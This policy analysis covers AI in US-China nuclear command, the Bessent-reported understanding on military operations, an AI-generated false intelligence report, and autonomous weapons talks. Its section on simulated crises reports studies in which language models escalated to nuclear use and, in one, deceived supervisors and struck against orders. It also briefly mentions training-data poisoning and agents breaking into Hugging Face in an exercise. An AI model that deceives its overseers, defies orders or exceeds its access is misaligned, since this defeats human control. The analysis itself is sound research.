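The 99.9 percent figure misled the president, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and the program never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days, there would be about one real attack and ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct, even though the program judged 99.9 percent of days correctly.

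Nobody can be confident of the true error rate either. A machine-learning system learns from examples, and there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, warns that a system may do well in simulations and then struggle in real operations. Its recommendations can also seem more objective than a person's, so officers under pressure may rely on them too much. An enemy might corrupt the training data, for instance to make the system ignore a particular threat, and the damage could stay hidden until a crisis.

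The example shows that the Lima sentence does not address the risk of a warning system mistaking an exercise for an attack. A system without AI can make the same mistake, and a better program might have recognised the exercise. The example therefore does not show that AI makes such errors more common, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

### Red lines one step at a time

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Sun Chenghao (2026) calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and says that both sides should also weigh AI's benefits. To build on Lima, he proposes that the two countries break nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into stages of deployment and decision, identify the risks at each stage, and look for red lines that both can accept.

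There are two good reasons to think he is right about a complete ban. First, both militaries see uses for AI that have little to do with launching weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, lists predicting when equipment will need repair among the possible benefits, but warns that some of the risks come from the nature of machine learning itself. Second, some of these uses seem more likely to prevent an accident than to cause a war, such as a program that warns of a failing pump on a submarine.

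A complete ban would also need a boundary between AI and other software. RSIS counts as AI only systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow rules written in advance. This distinction is harder to apply in practice than in theory, because many programs mix the two. Armed forces also used computers in missile warning long before the current kind of AI existed. The United States and China could easily end up banning different things.

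Sun does not say what the red lines should be. One possibility, based on the false warning above, is for each country to promise not to treat an attack as confirmed until people had checked the warning against a separate sensor whose data the AI had not processed. If that sensor also gave a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent of the program's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only one day in a million. With the same chance of a real attack as before, an alarm from both would be right about 99 times out of 100.

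Real sensors are not fully independent, so the true gain would be smaller. The check would also take minutes that a president may not have, and a country with fewer warning satellites and radars would find it harder to carry out. Still, the rule would address the danger directly without requiring either side to remove AI from its forces.

Sun thinks nuclear secrecy, verification problems and a lack of trust leave little room for transparency in the near term, and he would rather deepen the existing consensus than rush into substantive military talks. He would let experts and retired officers work on the details first. He also suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, and extending it to other strategic systems once the two sides agree on which ones to include.

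### The case for a wider ban

Critics of a narrow approach argue that most of the danger lies outside the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the Lima statement but says that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI elsewhere in nuclear command may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. The article calls for the risks in every part of the system to be thoroughly examined.

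A broad rule would also be harder to weaken gradually. If negotiators discuss AI one step at a time, each military can treat any step not yet prohibited as permitted, and both could keep installing the software during years of talks. A ban on AI in warning and targeting would at least require the side that wants an exception to justify it. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill that would bar the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

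Some governments without nuclear weapons want stricter control too. Zimbabwe (2025), explaining a vote at the United Nations, said that nuclear weapons must remain under "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminate them. The Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) reported that at a conference in December 2026, 75 states that support the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned of the dangers of AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

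The disagreement is largely about whether AI makes false warnings more or less likely. Banning AI from early warning would make a mistaken launch more likely if it catches errors that tired officers would miss, but keeping it would be reckless if it adds errors of its own and people trust it anyway. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and the militaries may not know either, because they lack data from real attacks. This uncertainty is a stronger argument for not letting a warning rest on AI alone than for banning AI altogether. The nuclear-armed states have also shown no sign of accepting a total ban, so Sun's approach is the more practical of the two, provided that somebody proposes a red line.

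### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly tried to set a broader standard on 1 December 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that contain AI. That wording covers all six steps. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It took note of the Lima statement and encouraged other countries to make similar ones.

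The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against and China abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The resolution is not legally binding.

According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar, but it abstained. The resolution mentions one benefit of AI, checking that states are disarming, but it treats AI inside nuclear command only as a danger. Russia objected that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

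The United States opposed a separate resolution on military AI in general, telling the committee that prepared the resolutions that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The Assembly adopted that resolution on the same day as the nuclear one, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that Washington had supported a similar text in 2024. Hostility to UN oversight probably influenced the American vote on the nuclear resolution as well, but the United States gave a different reason for that vote.

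The votes show that both countries resist a commitment that reaches beyond the launch decision, not that either wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. The American vote also makes it harder to act on Sun's suggestion that the two countries jointly promote human control through the United Nations. China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but the United States does not want it to have that role.

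### What American law requires

Congress put a limited version of human control into law in the annual defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which it passed the month after the Lima meeting. The text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says that the military's use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and the process for confirming that an order comes from the people entitled to give it.

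The law therefore covers transmission and execution, which the Lima sentence may or may not cover. Because it is a statute, Trump's memorandum of June 2026 could not cancel it. But the law is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. It also doesn't define "positive human action", so an officer who turned a key because of an instruction on a screen might satisfy it.

In the same section, Congress said that careful use of AI could strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. American law thus encourages the use of AI in the steps where the false warning caused problems, while cautioning that the software must not put strategic weapons at greater risk.

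Several members of Congress want a firmer rule. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three House members from both parties sought a ban on AI making launch decisions. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed one in March 2026 in a bill that would also restrict domestic surveillance. Her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), says the decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines".

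The best prospect has been the nuclear prohibition in the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, although the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the full Senate then failed to open debate on the bill in July, when a procedural motion fell short, 50 votes to 46. The House passed its own version that month. Congress does not appear to have finished the act since, so the prohibition is still a proposal.

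China has no comparable public law, so even if Congress adopted the draft, Washington would still have only China's sentence from Lima.

### What an outsider could check

Neither country can confirm that the other keeps a human in charge of launch. Budgets, military journals and exercises might show that an army is buying AI for its warning centres. They would not show whether a person could still overrule the software, or whether an engineer had connected it to the launch system, so a violation might not become clear until a launch.

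An inspection would have to be extremely intrusive to confirm that humans control the decision to launch. Inspectors would need to see the software, the communications network and the procedures for sending an order. A country that understood all of this could learn how to fool its rival's sensors or block its rival's orders, so neither government has reason to allow such an inspection.

Some information would be safer to exchange. Each government could state how many people must confirm a warning, whether they must use separate sensors, and whether a person must act before a launch order goes out. It would not need to give names, locations or code. The UN resolution already asks nuclear-weapon states to share measures of this kind voluntarily, as far as their security allows. The other government could not verify the answers, but it could compare them with later statements and ask about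 any contradiction. American officials could also compare China's answers with intelligence.

The promise has some practical uses, although a sceptic can fairly say it is worth very little because nobody can check it and neither side wants to do what it rules out. An American or Chinese officer who objects to a risky design can cite his own president's words. Diplomats can begin the next talks by asking how each side puts the principle into practice, without arguing about the principle again. Washington also learned something new from China's agreement, because Beijing had recently refused to endorse a broader document. The promise may still do harm if leaders treat the nuclear problem as solved and neglect the warning systems.

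The promise is credible because breaking it would bring almost no benefit, but that could change. Automatic retaliation would become more attractive to China if it came to believe that an American first strike could kill its leaders and destroy most of its missiles, and to the United States if it lost confidence in its submarines. Either country would then be most tempted to break the promise, and the other would have no reliable way of knowing whether it had done so.

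## Major military operations: human involvement and machine advice

Beyond the nuclear promise, Trump and Xi may have agreed in November 2026 to keep people involved in some of the smaller decisions about force that armed forces make every day. Almost all the evidence for this comes from one television interview.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI, and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times reported that he presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip.

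The interviewer asked Bessent how Washington could limit military AI together with China while also trying to win the AI race. Bessent treated these as separate matters, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times. He said the United States had to stay ahead because Chinese models were dangerous and American ones were the best defence against them. He did not suggest that the understanding with China would slow either country's work on AI.

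China's account of the meeting is different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. It presents human control of AI as something Xi urged, not as a result of the talks, whereas it uses the word "agreed" for an action plan for the general relationship.

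At the White House on 20 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. None of these reported remarks mentions armed forces. The White House did not answer when The Epoch Times asked about the agreement, and VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Neither government seems to have confirmed or denied Bessent's version since.

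Bessent may have described a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to write down. He was on the trip and is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Or he may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military commitment. The public record fits both explanations. China's silence is harder to explain because it has said since 2021 that weapons should stay under human control, so it would lose little by confirming his account.

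Either way, a Chinese officer will not find this commitment in his own government's account, whereas both governments published the nuclear sentence from Lima. Both can be precise when they choose to be. For example, the White House fact sheet from the September summit, as described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), specified that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of coal in each of the next two years.

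### "Major", "involved" and "autonomous"

Bessent's three versions differ in scope. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would include a program's choice of which truck takes fuel to which base. The other two cover only major actions. The last covers only the launch of an operation and does not address what software may do once the operation is under way.

Nobody has said publicly what makes an operation major. The test could be the number of troops, the expected deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war, and an operation can rank high on one of these and low on another. Sending 5,000 marines to help after a flood, for example, is far less likely to start a war than firing a single torpedo at a submarine. The risk of war with each other matters most for two nuclear powers, but a commander will find it hard to judge in advance because it depends on how the other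 side reacts.

Being "involved" requires little. A person is involved in an attack if they pick the target, approve a target that software picked, watch the system ready to stop it, or switched it on that morning. The American glossary's term "meaningful human control" is much stricter, but Bessent did not use it.

"Autonomous" is no clearer, since China's narrow definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop. Applied to a whole campaign, that definition would allow software to plan and run an offensive as long as a general could call it off. It is also unclear whether Bessent meant autonomous weapons or autonomous operations. The two differ because a general can order an attack in the ordinary way and carry it out with a thousand weapons that each choose their own targets.

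### Four cases

The vagueness would matter less if both governments could still recognise the important cases. Four examples suggest that they often could not.

An American destroyer's crew might set its air defences to automatic because a fast, low-flying missile would leave them less than a minute to react. The system then detects, selects and fires on targets without further human involvement, possibly hours after a person switched it on. Neither navy would give up such a defence, and American rules exempt many systems of this kind from senior review. Shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. But the system could mistake a Chinese patrol aircraft for a missile and kill its crew, which would have major consequences even though nobody had decided to attack.

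Suppose a commander orders 300 drones to sink any landing ships they find in part of the Taiwan Strait. The drones divide the area among themselves, find the ships and choose which to hit. One of Bessent's versions rules out operations launched "without a human being involved", so it allows this one, which a commander ordered. Another seems to forbid it, because software carried out a major military action and picked every target, so each government could quote the version it preferred.

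In the third case, an intelligence officer tells an AI agent to get into a port's computer network and watch naval supplies. The agent finds that the port shares a login with the regional power company and gets in through the power company. The officer was involved at the start but never chose the power company as a target, just as nobody ordered the agents in the July safety exercise to break into Hugging Face. The officer also could not have said at the start whether the operation was major. If the agent damages something, he may find out only when the power fails.

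In the last case, a brigade commander receives a warning from a planning program that an enemy battery is about to fire on his troops. The screen shows a map, a recommended strike, a 94 percent confidence figure and a countdown. He approves the strike after eight seconds. All of Bessent's versions permit this, since a person made the decision and could have refused. Yet in eight seconds he could not have examined even one of the images behind the recommendation. Better definitions of "major" and "autonomous" would not help here, because his decision was only as good as the program's advice.

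### Why people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Even competent people are prone to it. An officer whose program recommends 20 strikes a day and is wrong once in a thousand times would encounter a mistake about every fifty days, and might not notice it. After a month of good recommendations, careful checking would feel like a waste of time. A more reliable program makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives its user less practice at catching them.

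Checking also uses up time, which armed forces buy these systems to save. The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three parts: "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to the second part, where it sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The commander in the example could have asked for the images and the time each was taken, but this would have used up several of the minutes that the program saved him.

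The commander also had a personal reason to agree with the software. He could blame it if he followed a bad recommendation, but if he overruled a good one and his soldiers died, he would have to explain that decision alone.

People can make fatal decisions when a machine wrongly identifies a target, as happened with a much older system in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. An American Patriot air defence battery identified a British Tornado jet, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radar missile. It seemed to be heading straight for the battery, so the Patriot crew decided to fire, killing both men in the jet. A British inquiry found several causes, including the Patriot's broad criteria for identifying such missiles and the training of the Patriot crew.

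People do not always trust machines too much, however. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to trained officers, but it suggests that training can help and that a short introduction to a new tool could be worse than none.

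Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions people must make. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment in the American armed forces and protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads. A commander who never plans a strike himself will eventually be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. According to Frudd, Congress has passed neither bill.

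### The false report about a Chinese ship

The false intelligence report from the Iran war is the closest thing to a real example between the United States and China. Almost everything known about it comes from one CNN story published on 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The many later accounts retell that story.

According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (usually intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report and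 sent it across the military.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the interception.

According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), CNN's sources were all unnamed, and some parts of the story had more sources than others. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said that military aircraft were already in the air. The claim that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" comes from a single source. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

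The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. It did not reply to CNN. An official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans and is committed to verifying its intelligence. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that the inspectors general (the departments' internal watchdogs) be given unrestricted access to investigate. Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the Senate intelligence and armed services committees, so they may know more than they can reveal. But their letter cites public reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures.

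There is fairly good evidence that the US military nearly stopped a Chinese ship because of a faulty report that an analyst had made with AI. The claim that this nearly caused a war is one person's opinion, though War on the Rocks repeated it as fact within weeks. Boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge of nuclear smuggling, in the middle of another war, would certainly have been a serious incident. Beijing might have responded with force, or with a furious protest and a demand for compensation.

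An analyst can misread a ship's manifest without a chatbot, but AI made this mistake harder for others to spot because it put a weak conclusion into the format that officers are used to trusting. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, officials told CNN that the military has no single set of standards for verifying these tools' output, and several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. Some of these officials may have been unhappy with Hegseth's push for rapid adoption and glad to see it discredited, but their complaint matches the government auditors' October finding that practice inside the Pentagon was uneven.

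The understanding that Bessent described would not have prevented any of this. People took part at every stage. The analyst asked the question and sent out the report, and other officers planned the operation. A boarding party is also hardly a "major military operation". Someone averted a worse outcome by going back to the evidence before acting. That supports human involvement, but of a more demanding kind than Bessent's words require.

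### Language models in simulated crises

The ship report contained a factual mistake, but advice can also be bad when its facts are all correct, if the adviser is too quick to favour force. Researchers have tested language models for this tendency by putting them in charge of imaginary countries.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations, all played by copies of the same model, over fourteen turns. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in scenarios that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from trade deals and messages to a nuclear strike, and another model worked out the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five models showed statistically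 significant escalation early in the game, sometimes suddenly. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

That experiment had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. In the study, 214 national security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation then played through the same crisis. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach but differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices depended on which model the researchers used and on whether they asked it to decide directly or to simulate a discussion among advisers first. The simulated advisers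 agreed with each other far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

This last finding matters for machine advice. A real staff includes both cautious and bold people, and a commander learns from their disagreements. A model that simulates a staff may instead give the commander the same opinion from every simulated member.

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Two studies from 2025 covered more models. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with twelve models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Fujimoto and Benz report that some of the models took catastrophic actions or deceived their supervisors without being told to, and that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with stronger reasoning were not safer.

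The other 2025 study, from CSIS, is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues. It asked seven models to choose between policies in 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, rather than play a game. Qwen2 72B from China, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Two of the three more aggressive models were American, so the split did not follow nationality. But all seven treated countries differently to some degree, and they often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If that bias persists in military tools, an American staff could get more forceful advice than a Chinese staff that asks the same model about the same crisis.

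For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. No model surrendered or gave in to the other side's demands, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

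Payne's 95 percent figure comes from only 21 games in which the models were competing to win, so it does not show that a military planning program would recommend nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises. A model may also treat such a game as a story, and stories about nuclear crises rarely end in quiet compromise. All three models now have successors, and an army would adapt any model to its own doctrine before using it, which might make the model more or less cautious.

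A bigger difference between these games and a real headquarters is that in most of them the model was the leader, with nobody above it who could refuse. In a headquarters, a model would advise officers who have served for twenty years, know the people across the strait by reputation, and would have to live with the result. The most important question for human involvement is whether a staff decides differently with a model's advice than without it, and none of these experiments tested this. Lamparth and colleagues came closest, but their experts and their models played separately. To find out, researchers would have to give half the teams a model as an adviser and compare their decisions with those of the other half.

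The simulations are good evidence that models that seem interchangeable for office work give different advice about war, and that a deadline or a change in the instructions can shift that advice considerably. Someone consulting a model under a deadline would not know what kind of advice it tends to give.

### A narrower rule

Washington and Beijing could make the Shenzhen understanding clearer by replacing "major" with a description of the target. For example, they could promise not to use force against each other's forces on a machine's recommendation until a person had reviewed that recommendation. An officer usually knows whether a ship is American or Chinese, but may not know whether an operation counts as major.

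The promise would then depend on the word "reviewed" as it now depends on "involved", so it would need to define the term. The reviewer would have to see the evidence behind the recommendation, not just a summary, and at least some of that evidence should not have passed through the software that made the recommendation. The reviewer would need the authority to reject the recommendation, and the staff would record the reviewer's identity and the time of the decision. The commander who approved a strike in eight seconds would fail this test unless someone else had checked the evidence for him.

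The case of the ship in the Middle East shows two gaps in that version. The ship seems to have been a cargo vessel rather than part of China's forces, so the promise would have to cover any ship or aircraft under the other country's flag. It would also have to cover boarding as well as shooting. The officers planning the operation did not realise at first that the report came from a chatbot, so they would not have known that the rule applied. Analysts would have to label anything AI produced, and the label would have to stay on the text when others copied it. Biden's 2024 framework had required a similar warning.

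Automatic defence against missiles would need an exception, or both navies would reject the rule. The exception is uncomfortable because the Patriot crew in 2003 believed they were shooting at a missile, and would have claimed the exception in good faith. The two countries could reduce the risk of such mistakes by allowing automatic fire only where crewed aircraft are unlikely to be flying, or by telling each other in a crisis where these defences are switched on. Cyber operations are probably best left out, because the two governments would first have to agree on when breaking into a computer counts as force.

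The rule would slow both sides down, and both want speed. Neither would keep it in a full war, with hundreds of recommendations an hour. It would be useful in the days before a war, when forces are close together, nobody has fired yet, and a single mistaken attack could do the most harm. Both sides could also spare a few minutes for review more easily then.

A promise that covered only US and Chinese forces would leave a gap, because a crisis between the two countries could easily begin with an attack on a Japanese, Philippine or Taiwanese ship. Adding allies would help with Japan and the Philippines, but Beijing would never sign a text that listed Taiwan's navy beside those of independent states. Bessent's broader principle does not have this gap, so the two governments would do well to keep it and treat the narrower promise as an application of it.

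Neither country could watch the other carry out a review. After an incident, however, a government could support its account with the staff record, which would show who checked the recommendation, when, and whether that person had a second source. It could send the record through the AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September, without revealing how the software works. A government could forge such a record, but it would have to do so within hours and make it consistent with whatever the other side's radars and intercepts had picked up.

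Both governments could first publish Bessent's sentence in English and Chinese. Translators would then have to choose a Chinese word for "involved", and Beijing would have to decide whether it had agreed to the sentence.

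## Autonomous weapons: a narrow ban or rules for encounters

The two governments could ban weapons that operate without any human involvement, which would avoid an argument over how much involvement to require. China has proposed such a ban at the United Nations, but its version is so narrow that it would affect almost no weapons now in service. A less demanding option would be to set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft act when they meet the other side's forces, without restricting the weapons themselves.

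### China's five traits

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the convention's expert group, proposes that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by treaty and that each state regulate "acceptable" ones in its own way.

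An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

1. It carries enough explosive, or another payload, to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the scenario and the target.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

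The ban would cover only weapons with all five traits. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, contrasts this package with proposals to outlaw any lethal system that operates completely outside human control. China added that its list might not be complete. If a weapon must have every trait on the list to be banned, each new trait would narrow the ban.

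Three examples show how little the ban would cover. The first is the loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one such munition, the Israeli Harpy, as virtually indistinguishable from a lethal autonomous weapon. The second is the swarm of 300 drones that a commander sends to sink landing ships. The third is a hypothetical uncrewed submarine that hunts warships and changes its tactics after each attack.

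| Trait | Radar-hunting munition | Swarm sent against landing ships | Self-learning submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Disputable: a person chose the area but not the radar | Disputable: a person chose the area but not the ships | Probably, while it is out of contact |
| Impossible to stop | Only without a working radio link | Only if the enemy jams the links | Not if it surfaces for orders |
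| Kills whatever the target | No | No | No, unless it learns to ignore its limits |
| Learns beyond what people expect | No | No | Yes |
| **Banned?** | **No** | **No** | **No, unless all its limits fail** |

The ban would apply only to weapons that kill indiscriminately, so it would cover almost nothing an army would want, because a weapon that attacks whatever it meets is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to it. China named the convention's protocol on blinding lasers as a model, but that protocol went further by banning a weapon that a soldier could aim at one enemy and nobody else.

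China's two classes also leave some weapons unclassified. An acceptable weapon must always stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A radar-hunting munition that has lost its radio link does not meet that standard, but it also lacks at least two of the traits that define an unacceptable one. Many of the weapons that worry other governments fit neither class.

China argued for a narrow definition because much of the technology has civilian uses, so a broad one would raise more objections and make any result less likely. It also argued that a weapon can be autonomous at one stage of an attack, such as observation, without becoming indiscriminate. In its view, a general ban might therefore weaken legitimate defence and peaceful technology. China also acknowledged the military appeal of autonomy, which makes weapons less dependent on people and more likely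 to survive on the battlefield.

The definition spares whatever China is building, but that does not prove it was written for that purpose, because it spares American weapons just as thoroughly. CNAS notes that both countries have made uncrewed systems a focus of their plans for air and sea forces, and that these systems will need some autonomy because each side expects to disrupt the other's communications. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but with the qualification "on use only", which would leave it free to develop and stockpile the weapons. Still, a narrow treaty may do more than a broad one if the major powers would sign only the narrow one.

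A ban on all weapons that nobody can stop would matter much more than a ban that added other conditions. Neither military would readily accept it, because an enemy can use jamming to cut off any weapon from its operators. They might accept a weaker rule requiring a weapon that loses contact to end its attack after a set time or at the edge of a set area. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires something close to this, and the rule would bring China's practice closer to its own principle that people should be able to halt a weapon.

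### The American case for existing law

The United States would rather apply the existing law of war than write a treaty on autonomous weapons. That law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. It binds commanders whatever weapon they use, and it does not go out of date when technology changes, as a treaty's definition of autonomous weapons might.

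The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, agrees that the law applies but thinks it is not enough. In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. But commanders cannot weigh the harm to civilians in advance if they cannot predict what the weapon will hit. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

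The American aim has hardly changed since 2021, when Washington proposed that states spend two years considering a voluntary code of conduct. According to Human Rights Watch, the proposal received little support. Washington took a harder line on the United Nations in 2025, but its diplomats kept working inside the weapons convention, where every decision requires consensus and the United States can therefore block any it opposes.

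### What the expert group agreed on

The convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to diplomats the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The states agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, on the need for control and human judgment to keep their use lawful, and on measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. They did not settle whether any of this should become binding.

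Several delegations regretted what the group had cut to reach the final text. Austria complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, which had been in every earlier draft, and that the wording on prohibitions was weaker.

The shared description is the most useful part for Washington and Beijing because they have defined these weapons so differently. The American delegate said that such an agreement had "long eluded us". But Italy praised the description for being broad enough to refine later, and Colombia wanted future work to include the chair's spoken statements on how to interpret it. States may already be interpreting it differently, so it is too early to assume that the two governments would now classify a radar-hunting drone the same way.

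The United States welcomed the report and asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It wanted more work on how the law of war applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. To build confidence, it also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal duties. China had suggested much the same in 2022, when it supported exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops. The two governments could start such an exchange between themselves without waiting for a treaty.

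In its own statement at the session, which was only a few sentences long, China welcomed the report, supported further development of rules within the convention, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction.

### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met in Geneva the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. Alabama Public Radio reported that the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, three years longer than it had asked for in 2021.

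States reached the compromise on 21 November. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate" the text. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

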